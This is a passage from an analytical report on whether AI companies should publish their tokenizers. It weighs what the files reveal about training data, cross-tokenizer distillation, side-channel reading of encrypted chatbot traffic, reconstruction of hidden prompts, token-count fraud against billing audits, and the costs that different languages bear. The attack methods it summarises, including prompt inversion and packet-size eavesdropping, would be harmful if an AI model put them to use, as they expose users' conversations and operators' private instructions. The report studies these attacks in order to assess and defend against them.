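| 140,000 | 0.736 | 0.816 | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

In both studies, larger vocabularies leak more because they have room for rarer strings. OpenAI's o200k_base and the Gemma 3 tokenizer have large vocabularies, so they are among the more vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.7's tokenizer has about 15,000 pieces, according to ctok, so it would probably leak much less even if Anthropic published it.

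Large websites are also easier to detect. Tong and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.882 for sites with 800 to 1,200 pages when the tokenizer had a vocabulary of 200,000. They could identify even a single document with perfect accuracy if it contained an invented string 40 times.

A positive result is more trustworthy when the developer used a larger share of the tested websites. Suppose an outsider tests 10,000 websites with the newer method and a vocabulary of 200,000. If the developer used half of them, the method would correctly flag about 1,840 and wrongly flag 50. If the developer used only 100, it would correctly flag about 37 and wrongly flag 99, so most of the flagged websites would be false positives.

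These experiments probably overstate the risk for commercial tokenizers. Each tokenizer was trained on roughly 800,000 web pages, so some of its tokens occurred fewer than 64 times in the training text, and a single website could easily determine whether such a token entered the vocabulary. If a company trained its tokenizer on 100 times as much text, a token would have to occur far more often to be included, and a website of the same size would affect far fewer tokens. Tong and colleagues could not test the method on commercial tokenizers, because no one outside the companies knows which websites they used.

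### The cost of removing rare tokens

A company can weaken this signal by deleting rare tokens before publishing the tokenizer. When Tong and colleagues removed every token that occurred fewer than 64 times, the AUC for a vocabulary of 200,000 fell from 0.771 to 0.717. For large websites, it was still 0.797. The deletion also made the average token cover 0.5% to 1.1% less text, so customers would pay for slightly more tokens.

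Jain and colleagues found that the same defence reduced their own method's AUC to 0.768. It helped more against confident identifications: at a false-alarm rate of 1%, their method found only about 13% to 16% of the included websites. They came close to eliminating the signal only by deleting about 115,000 tokens, more than half the vocabulary, which reduced the AUC to 0.591. Randomising the order of the merges left the AUC at about 0.71.

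### Which parts of the tokenizer each inference needs

Tong and colleagues also tried to identify websites in the training data by comparing merge orders, but did no better than guessing. Inferring the overall mixture of text and identifying a website therefore depend on different parts of the tokenizer. The mixture affects the order of thousands of common merges, while a single website mainly affects which rare tokens exist.

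| Inference | Part needed | Can a copy based on token counts supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precise shares of languages and code (Hayase and colleagues) | Merge list | No |
| Rough shares of languages and code (Hayase and colleagues) | Token counts | Yes |
| Use of a particular website (Tong and colleagues' best method; Jain and colleagues) | Complete vocabulary, including rare tokens | Only in part |
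| Use of a particular website (Tong and colleagues' faster method) | Complete vocabulary in merge order | No |
| Source of an odd token | That token, with its place in the order as a further clue | Sometimes |

ctoc and ctok have no merge list, so official publication would add one, if one exists, and probably some rare tokens. Token counts alone seem to be poor evidence of whether a particular website was in the training data. When Tong and colleagues tried to identify such websites by how compactly the tokenizer encoded their text, the AUC was about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

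The gap between a reconstruction and the official file may narrow, since outsiders can keep using counts to confirm more tokens, and completing the vocabulary mainly takes effort. The merge order would be harder to recover, and Claude's current tokenizer may not have an ordinary merge list. Without one, Hayase's method wouldn't work, but the tests for particular websites might still work, since Tong and colleagues got similar results with another type of tokenizer that chooses its vocabulary differently.

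A company that published only its vocabulary could still reveal the merge order. Hayase and colleagues point out that anyone can rebuild the merge list from a vocabulary listed in the order the tokens were created, which is how many developers number them. An alphabetical list would hide the merge order, but customers could not use it to reproduce the standard splits.

In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) suggest that a company could solve this problem by no longer using the merge list. They split text by repeatedly taking the longest token that fits, then gave it to Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 65.6% to 70.5%, but its score for translating Czech into English fell from 0.685 to 0.633. They acknowledge that hiding merge lists would make it harder to audit training data. Hiding the lists also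 would not stop anyone from looking for rare tokens in the vocabulary.

### Differences between the tokenizer's text and the model's

All these methods examine the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. Tong and colleagues say that several developers, including Google and DeepSeek, trained their tokenizers on the models' own training data. But the original LLaMA seems to be an exception. Meta reported that 82% of the model's training examples came from two collections of web pages and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's training text was only 11.3% English web pages but 23.1% books, and suggested that Meta had trained the tokenizer on a different mixture.

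The figure for Llama 3 is even easier to misread. Meta said that more than 5% of the model's training data was non-English, while the estimate for the text used to learn the tokenizer's added merges was 48.5%. Meta probably chose that text to improve a tokenizer that already handled English well. An outsider who took 48.5% as the non-English share of the model's training data could overestimate it by a factor of almost ten.

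The Reddit usernames may be another case of this mismatch. One reader suggested that OpenAI filtered out the counting posts after training the tokenizer, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 hardly ever saw the names. According to the later post on glitch tokens, such filtering probably doesn't explain most of them. For example, the post reports that the glitch token " practition" occurs 13 times in a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, and explains it as a leftover piece of "practitioner".

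Companies also reuse tokenizers. Most of Llama 3's vocabulary reflects text that OpenAI chose, and ChatGLM, a model from Zhipu, uses an OpenAI tokenizer. OpenAI kept o200k_base from GPT-4o through the GPT-5 series, so the estimate of 39% describes a sample from 2024 or earlier and is weak evidence of what GPT-5 was trained on. A positive result for a website is evidence that whoever trained the tokenizer had the text, but the model may have seen the text even if the result is negative.

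### Who could use this information

Competitors could benefit from accurate estimates of a company's data mixture. Hayase and colleagues note that few organisations can afford the experiments needed to choose good proportions, and that these choices strongly affect the model. But the LLaMA examples suggest that the proportions in a tokenizer's training data are an unreliable guide to those in the model's, and they become less useful as the company changes its data.

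The tests for particular websites could help rights holders. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had trained models on Reddit users' data without permission. In such a dispute, a tokenizer could justify further investigation, but with error rates like those in the table it would be weak proof by itself. Companies may therefore have commercial and legal reasons to withhold a tokenizer even if secrecy adds little security.

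The same tests can also threaten privacy, especially if a rare string belongs to one person. "davidjl" was already a public username, but a private identifier that appeared often enough in the training data could also become a token. Deleting rare tokens before publication is most worthwhile when they include private identifiers.

Auditors could use the merge list to check a company's claims about its data or to find languages it has neglected, but they need the company's cooperation unless the list is public.

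People who want to misuse a model gain less. Hayase and colleagues suggest that estimates of the training mixture could help an attacker decide which kinds of text to look for when testing what a model has memorised. Rare tokens may also be glitch tokens. Someone planning to poison a future model might want to know which websites a company collects, but they could easily guess the popular public ones without a tokenizer. Knowing that 39% of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English saves almost no work for someone trying to jailbreak the model.

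## Copying models and reading users' prompts

Some attackers want to copy a model's abilities, and others want to find out what people have asked it. Both can learn a lot from the text or network traffic a service produces, and they rarely need its tokenizer.

### Copying a model from its written answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the copier collects only the text of the teacher's answers to many questions and trains the student to write similar ones. The student's own tokenizer splits this text, so it doesn't matter how the teacher's tokenizer split it. In the earlier toy example, the teacher could write "then" as th+en or t+he+n, and the student would receive the same four letters.

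US officials see this kind of copying as a current threat. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. The agencies recommended three immediate actions, none of which involves the tokenizer: detecting suspicious use, subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, and sharing intelligence between companies.

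Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign by MiniMax, one of the six companies. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That left little time to reconstruct a tokenizer, although that model may have used the same one as its predecessor.

A search found no statement by an AI company giving distillation as a reason for withholding its tokenizer. But the Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is likely why Google stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning traces, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Gemini's tokenizer is still public, so Google probably thinks copiers would gain more from the reasoning traces.

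### Copying a model from its log-probabilities

A written answer shows only the token the model chose at each step. Log-probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were, so a student model can learn more from the same amount of text. *TokAlign* (2025) tested this with three teachers and 235 million tokens of training text. Students that had adopted the teacher's vocabulary and learned from its probabilities did significantly better than students that learned from its written answers.

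This form of distillation traditionally required both models to have the same tokenizer, because the standard method assumes a shared vocabulary and predictions at the same points in the text (*CSD*, 2026). Suppose the teacher splits "then" into th+en and the student splits it into t+he+n. Within the word, the teacher makes a prediction after "th", but the student makes them after "t" and "the", so their predictions can't be compared until the end of the word. The teacher may also assign a high probability to a token that isn't in the student's vocabulary.

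Researchers have largely overcome this obstacle since 2025. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) compares the probabilities that the two models give to longer chunks of text, which begin and end at the same place for both. For example, if the teacher gives "th" a probability of 0.5 and then "en" a probability of 0.4, its probability for the word "then" is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the student splits the word into three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, its probability for the word is 0.1, and training would raise it towards 0.2. The paper reports better results than earlier methods when distilling a large mathematical model into a much smaller general-purpose model with a different tokenizer.

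A single probability for each chunk leaves out the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives. Later methods are designed to keep more of this information. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) builds a map between the two vocabularies, starting from the text of their tokens. It had the highest average accuracy of the cross-tokenizer methods tested in all four pairings of teacher and student, and using complementary teachers added another 1.3 percentage points. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) shows how to calculate the exact probability of a text under a different byte-pair vocabulary.

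The student therefore no longer needs the same tokenizer as the teacher, but most of these methods still use the teacher's vocabulary. An older method relies less on that vocabulary. According to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), it sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and matches them by rank, ignoring which token each probability belongs to.

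Publishing a tokenizer could save some work for an attacker who is copying a model and can see its full set of output probabilities. But most commercial APIs no longer return the full set, and this limit hinders the attacker much more than a secret tokenizer does.

### Reading encrypted replies

An eavesdropper on a user's Wi-Fi network or at their internet provider can see the encrypted traffic between the user and a chatbot. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each packet of data. If the service streams one token per packet, the eavesdropper can use the sizes to work out how many characters each token has. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the reply "I need more details about your rash." An eavesdropper would see the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, which count the space before each word after the first.

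Many sentences fit the same lengths. Weiss and colleagues counted at least 880 English nouns with four letters and 905 with five, so a sentence with one unknown noun of each length could be read in nearly 800,000 ways. They trained language models to guess the most likely text, using the reply's earlier sentences as context.

In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 replies, the researchers recovered the topic of the opening segment, roughly the first sentence, in 55% of cases. They reconstructed 29% of the openings very closely and 14% perfectly. For whole replies, they recovered the topic in 38% of cases and reconstructed the text very closely in 5%. Their test for a correct topic was lenient. It counted one reconstruction about alcohol's effect on sleep patterns as a success, although the original sentence was about alcohol's effect on liver function.

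The results varied with how a service sent its tokens. On real traffic, the attack identified the opening's topic in 36% to 38% of cases for ChatGPT's website and 30% to 41% for Microsoft's Copilot, depending on the time of day. The rate was only 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

A version trained on sample replies from the target model, GPT-4, recovered the topic of 55% of the openings, compared with 5% for one trained on ordinary web text. Chatbots often start their answers with stock phrases, which are easy to recognise from their token lengths.

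It is less clear how much the tokenizer mattered. Weiss and colleagues wrote that major vendors do not keep their tokenizers secret, although Claude 3's was unpublished. An attacker with the tokenizer can calculate token lengths for any set of sample replies. Without it, they could use the service as a customer and observe the lengths in their own traffic, as Rando and Tramèr did with Claude 3. The method, trained only on GPT-4 replies, worked on Copilot, but Copilot also ran on GPT-4, so this did not test the method on an unfamiliar tokenizer.

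Weiss and colleagues suggested adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in larger groups, or sending the whole reply at once. The internet company Cloudflare adopted random padding in March 2024.

### Recognising the topic of a conversation

Hiding the length of each token still leaves some information in the traffic. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise a chosen topic from packet sizes and timing alone. The Microsoft researchers recorded replies from 28 models to 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, and to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of traffic apart.

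McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if a classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. For the same 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic.

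That projection is much less certain than the scores. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 4,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper would get two or three false alarms in every 10,000 unrelated conversations, or around 13 for each target conversation found. The researchers caution that results in real use would depend on the actual traffic.

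The classifiers did not use a tokenizer, and the models with public tokenizers were not consistently easier targets. The best score was 91% for Claude 3 Haiku, whose tokenizer was unpublished, and between 82% and 84% for three Gemini models, whose tokenizer was public. Google sent many tokens together, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers estimated that each packet contained 18 to 56 tokens for the Gemini models and about six for Claude 3 Haiku. The estimate for Claude 3 Haiku also suggests that Anthropic had stopped streaming that model's replies one token at a time by 2025.

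Grouping is not the whole explanation, because Amazon's Nova Pro seemed to send single tokens and had a best score of only 78%.

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, all before the researchers published. Some other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each part of a streamed reply, and Microsoft copied it. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft says in its blog post on the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), that the attack is no longer a practical risk on its service.

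*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that traffic from defended services still leaked information to an eavesdropper who also had ordinary user access to the same application.

### Reconstructing a hidden prompt from a reply

Someone who can read a model's reply may want to recover the prompt that produced it, for example to copy the private instructions behind a competitor's application. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* that a model's probabilities for the next token contain a lot of information about the preceding text. They recovered 27% of prompts exactly from Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, but their main method needed a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which commercial APIs don't provide.

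In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict text backwards, so that it could work back to a likely prompt from the written reply alone. Collecting the training text took about 38 million tokens for each pass over the target model's vocabulary. At the illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, one pass would cost about $960 on a commercial API.

Suhail and colleagues say that this approach needs the target's tokenizer to recover the exact tokens of a prompt, but not to recover its meaning. In their main comparison, the backwards model was based on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used it to reconstruct prompts from Qwen's own replies and from those of Llama-2 7B, which has a different tokenizer.

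| Source of the replies | Exact-match score | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (same tokenizer) | 65% | 86% |
| Llama-2 7B (different tokenizer) | 17% | 84% |

The exact-match score probably measures the share of matching tokens, not the share of prompts recovered in full. Suhail and colleagues define it as a test of whether the whole prompt is identical, but their token-overlap score is slightly lower, which would be impossible under that definition.

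The similarity score also makes the reconstructions look better than they are. A competing method that recovered almost nothing exactly still scored 65%. But the small difference between 86% and 84% supports the claim that the tokenizer matters little for recovering meaning.

An attacker often needs only the meaning of a prompt. Someone copying a competitor's instructions, for example, can use a paraphrase if it produces similar replies. Recovering the exact text matters more when the prompt contains a name, an account number or a password.

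### How much a published tokenizer would save

| Aim | What publication saves the attacker | Evidence on the size of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from written answers | Nothing | The student uses its own tokenizer |
| Copying from log-probabilities | Working out the teacher's vocabulary | No measurement found |
| Reading replies from token lengths | Collecting new sample replies | About $3,100 in the estimate below |
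| Recognising a topic from traffic | Nothing | The classifiers use only packet sizes and timing |
| Recovering a prompt's meaning | Very little | Similarity of 86% with the same tokenizer and 84% with a different one |
| Recovering a prompt's exact tokens | Possibly a lot | Exact-match score of 65% with the same tokenizer and 17% with a different one |

The estimate for reading replies is based on the size of Weiss and colleagues' training set. They took about 570,000 GPT-4 replies from a public collection, averaging roughly 220 tokens each, or 125 million tokens in total. An eavesdropper without the tokenizer might have to generate a similar number of replies to observe their token lengths, which would cost about $3,100 at $25 per million output tokens. Publishing the tokenizer probably saves attackers less than this, because they could use the existing collection if they reconstructed the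 tokenizer accurately, and several attackers could share the data. It saves them nothing if the service hides token lengths well enough to defeat the method.

The largest measured difference was in exact prompt recovery, where the score was almost four times as high with a matching tokenizer. But Llama-2 7B differs from Qwen in architecture, size and training as well as tokenizer, so an experiment that changed only the tokenizer might find a much smaller effect.

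## What users and researchers gain from a published tokenizer

A published tokenizer lets customers check their bills and predict costs, and it helps outsiders study how a model treats different languages. A company can provide some of these benefits through its API instead. Anthropic's API has an endpoint that counts tokens, and Google's has one that also returns them.

| Use | Counting endpoint | Tokenizing endpoint | Published file |
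|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a bill | Partly, because the company supplies both numbers | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, for visible text |
| Predicting input costs | Yes, for most requests | Yes | Yes, without contacting the company |
| Comparing languages | Shows the size of the gap | Also shows how words split | Also shows how words split |
| Finding glitch tokens | Hardly | Only for strings the tester already suspects | Yes |
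| Checking a reseller's model | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Privacy tools that need a vocabulary | No | With difficulty | Yes |

### Checking a bill

Customers pay for each token, but only the company sees how many tokens the model wrote. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives companies a financial reason to overstate the number. In the paper's example, a model answers "Damascus" with two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the company reports four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word and pays twice as much. A dishonest company could advertise a lower price per token than its honest competitors and make up the difference by overcounting.

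They then considered a company that has to disclose the probability of each token it reports. Many services let the model choose only among the likeliest tokens, up to a set share of the total probability, so an unlikely token in the report would reveal the overcharging. Finding the longest split that passes this test is NP-hard, so it probably has no fast general solution, but a company can overcharge without finding the longest one. A simple program that split some tokens further, and kept the result only if it passed, overcharged by up to 11.2% on a small Llama model when the limit was 99% of the probability. At limits of 95% and 90%, the overcharge fell to 1.8% and 0.28%.

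These results come from a setting that makes a model's word choices unusually varied. They show that companies have an incentive to commit fraud, but don't show that any company has done so. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only charging by the character removes this incentive.

A published tokenizer is most useful for checking token counts for the customer's own text, because it splits that text in one standard way. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* describes such a check from July 2026. The company, which sells an AI coding tool, sent long and short messages to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It then subtracted the reported token count for the short message from the count for the long one, which removed the tokens added by the message template. The differences exactly matched those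 calculated with OpenAI's published tokenizer, o200k_base.

Small mismatches between local and reported token counts are not necessarily suspicious. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared local counts with those reported by Amazon's cloud service for three open models. The counts differed by 0.7% to 1.8%, and for one model the service reported the lower number.

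Token counts are harder to check for replies than for prompts, because a model sometimes writes a word as a non-standard series of tokens. A customer with the tokenizer can still compare the number of tokens billed with the standard count for the same text. If the billed number were persistently 11% higher, the customer would have good reason to ask the company for an explanation, even if each split looked plausible.

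Researchers have also proposed a statistical audit for visible text. It estimates how many tokens each reply should have and gathers evidence of overcharging over many replies. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a provider that added 10,000 tokens to every tenth reply and took 41 off each of the others. The total number of tokens rose by 50.85% over 1,000 replies without triggering the audit's alarm.

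A much simpler check, comparing each reply's reported token count with its length in bytes, would catch this version of the fraud. The figures imply that an honest reply averaged about 1,900 tokens, so an inflated one would average about 11,900. At four bytes per token, the 1,900 tokens of actual text take up only about 7,600 bytes, and no tokenizer of the kind described earlier can split them into more than 7,600 tokens. The audit missed the fraud because it relied on the accumulated evidence and did not judge each reply separately.

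A token-counting endpoint is a weaker check than a published tokenizer because the company being checked supplies the count. Customers could detect a bill that disagreed with the company's counter, but not a counter that overcounted. The ctok reconstruction has the same limitation because its developers fitted it to Anthropic's counts. Both are still useful for noticing unexplained changes. A published tokenizer also lasts longer. Anthropic offers counting for all active models, so customers may be unable to recheck an old bill after the model retires.

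### Charges that a tokenizer cannot verify

Companies charge for the tokens in a model's reasoning but often show customers only a summary. Without the full text, customers cannot check the token count, even with a perfect copy of the tokenizer.

Hoque and colleagues tested two audit methods designed for hidden reasoning. In the first, CoIn, the provider commits to a record of the reasoning in blocks of 256 tokens, and an auditor checks whether a sample of the blocks fits the answer. The researchers got past it by submitting the genuine reasoning several times. This inflated the token count by 1,469% on average, which would turn a correct $100 charge for reasoning into about $1,569. When the auditor rejected exact duplicates, slightly altered copies still inflated the count by 687%.

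The second method, PALACE, predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and the answer. Rewriting the answers in a longer style raised its predictions by 30% on average, which would let a provider report that many extra tokens without looking more suspicious. A provider that also tampered with the auditor's training data could raise the predictions by 247%.

Both methods fail because the provider controls the evidence. Hoque and colleagues suggest secure hardware that counts the tokens and signs the result, or cryptographic proof of the computation. A signed count alone would not be enough for hidden reasoning, because the provider could feed the counter invented text. Hoque and colleagues did not build either defence.

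A provider can also increase the billable output by interfering with how a model generates its replies. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) reports an audit of 15 real services, seven of which showed behavior consistent with such inflation. If the extra text is in the reply, a correct token count will match the inflated bill.

Publishing a tokenizer doesn't prove that the model uses it, either. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that a company could release one tokenizer and run another. Customers could then check their bills against the published tokenizer, but not whether its token counts reflect the computation they are paying for.

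### Predicting costs without the right tokenizer

Developers who don't have a model's tokenizer sometimes use another company's, or assume about four characters per token. Both methods considerably underestimate token counts for newer Claude models. The errors in this table follow from measurements by Playcode, Serval (2026) in *The Invisible Language Tax*, and Summerville in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*. Summerville analysed requests sent through OpenRouter.

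| Substitute counter | Text | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o200k_base | A TypeScript file (Playcode) | 42% |
| OpenAI's o200k_base | 1,000 English sentences (Serval) | 37% |
| OpenAI's o200k_base | The same sentences in French (Serval) | 43% |
| About four characters per token | Typical prompts of various lengths (Summerville) | 29% to 42% |

These errors can make a product fail as well as go over budget. English text that OpenAI's tokenizer counts as 100,000 tokens would take about 159,000 on Claude, which might exceed the limit the developer planned for.

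Differences between tokenizers also make per-token price lists misleading. Serval counted 84,000 tokens for a collection of English news on Claude, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 on the other tokenizers. If two companies charged the same price per token, the same text would cost over 50% more on Claude. Serval therefore recommends comparing prices per document.

Anthropic's counting endpoint avoids most of these errors. It currently allows 5,000 to 20,000 requests a minute, depending on the customer's tier. It rejects some requests that the model accepts, such as those that use web search or link to a document by URL, so the customer learns the count for these only from the model's reply.

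A published tokenizer is more convenient than a counting endpoint for some tasks, such as cutting a text of 100,000 characters to an exact number of tokens. With only the endpoint, a developer could find the cutting point by binary search, which takes about 17 requests. With the tokenizer, they can split the text once on their own computer and keep the tokens they need. Developers with confidential documents may also prefer not to send them to a company just to count their tokens.

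### The tokenizer change of April 2026

A tokenizer can change customers' costs while the listed price stays the same, as with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic charged the same as for Opus 4.6, which was $5 for a million tokens of input and $25 for a million of output. But it announced that the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. According to Summerville, Willison measured about 1.46 times as many on a long system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model).

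At an unchanged price, the cost of the same text rises in proportion to its token count. Take a customer whose monthly text came to 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens on Opus 4.6:

| Tokens for the same text | Input cost | Output cost | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 times | $500 | $250 | $750 | None |
| 1.35 times | $675 | $337.50 | $1,012.50 | 35% |
| 1.46 times | $730 | $365 | $1,095 | 46% |

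Conversations also reach the maximum length sooner. If the same text takes 1.35 times as many tokens, a fixed limit holds only 74% as much text, and at 1.46 times it holds 68%.

Customers' bills rose less than their token counts. Summerville studied over one million requests from users who switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. The new tokenizer produced 32% to 45% more tokens. For prompts above 2,000 tokens, costs for the same amount of text rose by 12% to 27%. One reason was prompt caching, which cuts the price of cached text by 90%. For the longest prompts, 93% of the extra tokens qualified for this discount. For prompts below 2,000 tokens, costs fell by 1.6% because the new model's replies were much shorter.

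Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* reports a similar result for 17,000 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The switch was associated with an average cost increase of 17%, after adjusting for the type and amount of work.

For this change, the counting endpoint was about as useful as a published tokenizer. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends counting the same request under both models before switching. Users could not have predicted from a tokenizer or the endpoint that the model would write shorter replies to short prompts.

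### Differences between languages

When a tokenizer needs more tokens for a language, the same request costs more in that language and less text fits in the context window. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) measured this in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, using 2,009 professionally translated sentences in 25 languages of India, with variants in different scripts counted separately. The table shows how many tokens four of these languages need for every token English needs.

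| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages, has reduced the gap for all four, so much of it comes from the tokenizer's design rather than the languages. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a support chatbot on GPT-4o with 100,000 conversations a month would cost about $600 in English, $1,090 in Marathi and $3,000 in Odia, converted from rupees. They assume that the gap is the same for support conversations as for the translated sentences.

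Other languages face similar gaps. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that Amharic needs 6.8 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer, down from about ten times on GPT-4's. An unfamiliar script is not the only cause. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found a larger gap on GPT-4o for Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, than for Bengali, Hindi, Tamil or Arabic. Even French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English on the seven tokenizers Serval tested.

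Researchers study published tokenizers much more thoroughly than secret ones. Serval measured 124 translations on six public tokenizers but only French and Chinese on Claude. On Claude, French took 45% more tokens than English, and Chinese took 15% more. Arimbur and colleagues left out Claude because it has no public tokenizer, and they gave the same reason for omitting Gemini. They could have used Gemma's tokenizer for Gemini, but they excluded that too because downloading it requires approval.

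Anthropic's endpoint could have filled much of this gap in the evidence. Counting the tokens in Serval's whole collection sentence by sentence would take about 250,000 requests, or 50 minutes at the lowest current rate limit. The researcher would also have to subtract the message template's tokens from each count. An early draft of Serval's paper subtracted eight tokens per sentence instead of seven, so all its Claude counts were too low.

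Token counts show the size of a gap, but explaining how it arises requires token boundaries. From these, Ovcharov could see that Gemma 2 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four tokens, mostly recognisable parts of the word, while Qwen3 breaks it into nine fragments. A tokenizing endpoint would supply the boundaries just as a published file does.

### Research and protection

Developers who build products on a model may want to search its vocabulary for suspicious entries that could be glitch tokens. A published tokenizer lets them search the whole vocabulary. With a tokenizing endpoint, they can check whether a string is a single token, but they have to think of the string first. The company can run a better test, so publication matters most if the company doesn't run one or doesn't share the results.

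A customer who buys access through a reseller may want to check that the reseller is serving the advertised model. Hoque and colleagues describe model substitution, in which a provider secretly uses a cheaper model. Token counts can expose a substitute that has a different tokenizer, just as they helped to identify Pony Alpha, and an official counting endpoint is enough for the comparison. But a dishonest reseller could run the advertised model's tokenizer and report those counts instead.

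The check also fails when both models use the same tokenizer, which is common for cheap and expensive models from one company. Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro split 1,400 sample sentences identically, although input for the Pro model costs more than four times as much at peak hours. Statistical tests of the model's output don't depend on a difference in tokenizers.

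Some privacy tools use the vocabulary directly. *AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes one that hides customers' text from the company running the model. The customer's software swaps each token for another according to a secret mapping, so the company sees only unreadable text. The software then translates the model's disguised replies back. The customer must first fine-tune the model (train it further) on text disguised the same way.

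In tests on four open models, the tool preserved more than 81% of their normal performance on average. Attempts to decipher the text recovered less than 0.22% of the disguised tokens, even with the fine-tuned model's weights. Kim and Kang do not claim a formal privacy guarantee and acknowledge that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

A counting endpoint cannot support such a tool, which needs the tokens themselves. But Kim and Kang say that the tokenizer doesn't have to be the target model's own, so a customer might be able to use another company's published one. Permission to fine-tune the model is a stricter requirement, and publishing a tokenizer does not provide it.

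## Disclosure policies open to AI companies

A company can disclose part of its tokenizer, or offer some of the benefits of publication without releasing a file. The table compares six policies, from most open to most secretive. OpenAI has followed the first, and Anthropic follows the fourth. Google combines the first and third by publishing Gemma's tokenizer and splitting text for customers on request.

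| Policy | What attackers gain | What users lose | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Rare tokens, merge order and special tokens | Nothing | Reveals clues about training data |
| Publish the vocabulary without the merge list | Rare tokens | Standard splits and counts, unless the company supplies them separately | Reveals fewer clues about training data |
| Offer a tokenizing endpoint | The exact split of any text they submit | Offline use and a searchable vocabulary | Running the endpoint |
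| Report exact counts only | Enough information for a reconstruction like ctok | Token boundaries as well | Running the endpoint |
| Report rounded counts | A slower route to a reconstruction | Accurate bills for short requests | Changing its billing and handling complaints |
| Charge by the character and report no tokens | Only indirect signals, such as the input limit | Token counts for planning | Profits that vary between languages |

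A company can't take back a tokenizer file once it has published it, and the file stays useful to attackers until the company adopts a new tokenizer. Restricting an endpoint is much quicker than replacing a tokenizer, so a cautious company could start with an endpoint and publish the file later. It could also leave the special tokens and message template out of the published file.

Publishing the vocabulary as an unordered list hides the merge order, which outsiders need for precise estimates of the training mixture. But it reveals the rare tokens, which someone looking for glitch tokens needs. This policy protects the company's choice of data from competitors better than it protects the model from attackers. The company would still have to report token counts for billing, and outsiders could use those counts to narrow down the merge order.

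A company that offers a tokenizing endpoint keeps its full vocabulary private and can limit requests or investigate unusual ones. But an endpoint that returns token IDs, as Google's does, can reveal part of the merge order, because IDs often follow that order. Returning only the text of each token would avoid this and still let customers compare token counts across languages or trim a document to a token limit.

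### Exact and rounded counts

Rounding token counts would slow reconstructions like ctok, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. A rounded count generally carries less information than an exact count but more than a yes-or-no answer about whether a text fits the input limit. The effort would therefore probably fall between that of ctoc and that of the GPT-2 experiment, which needed about 2,000 times as many queries per token.

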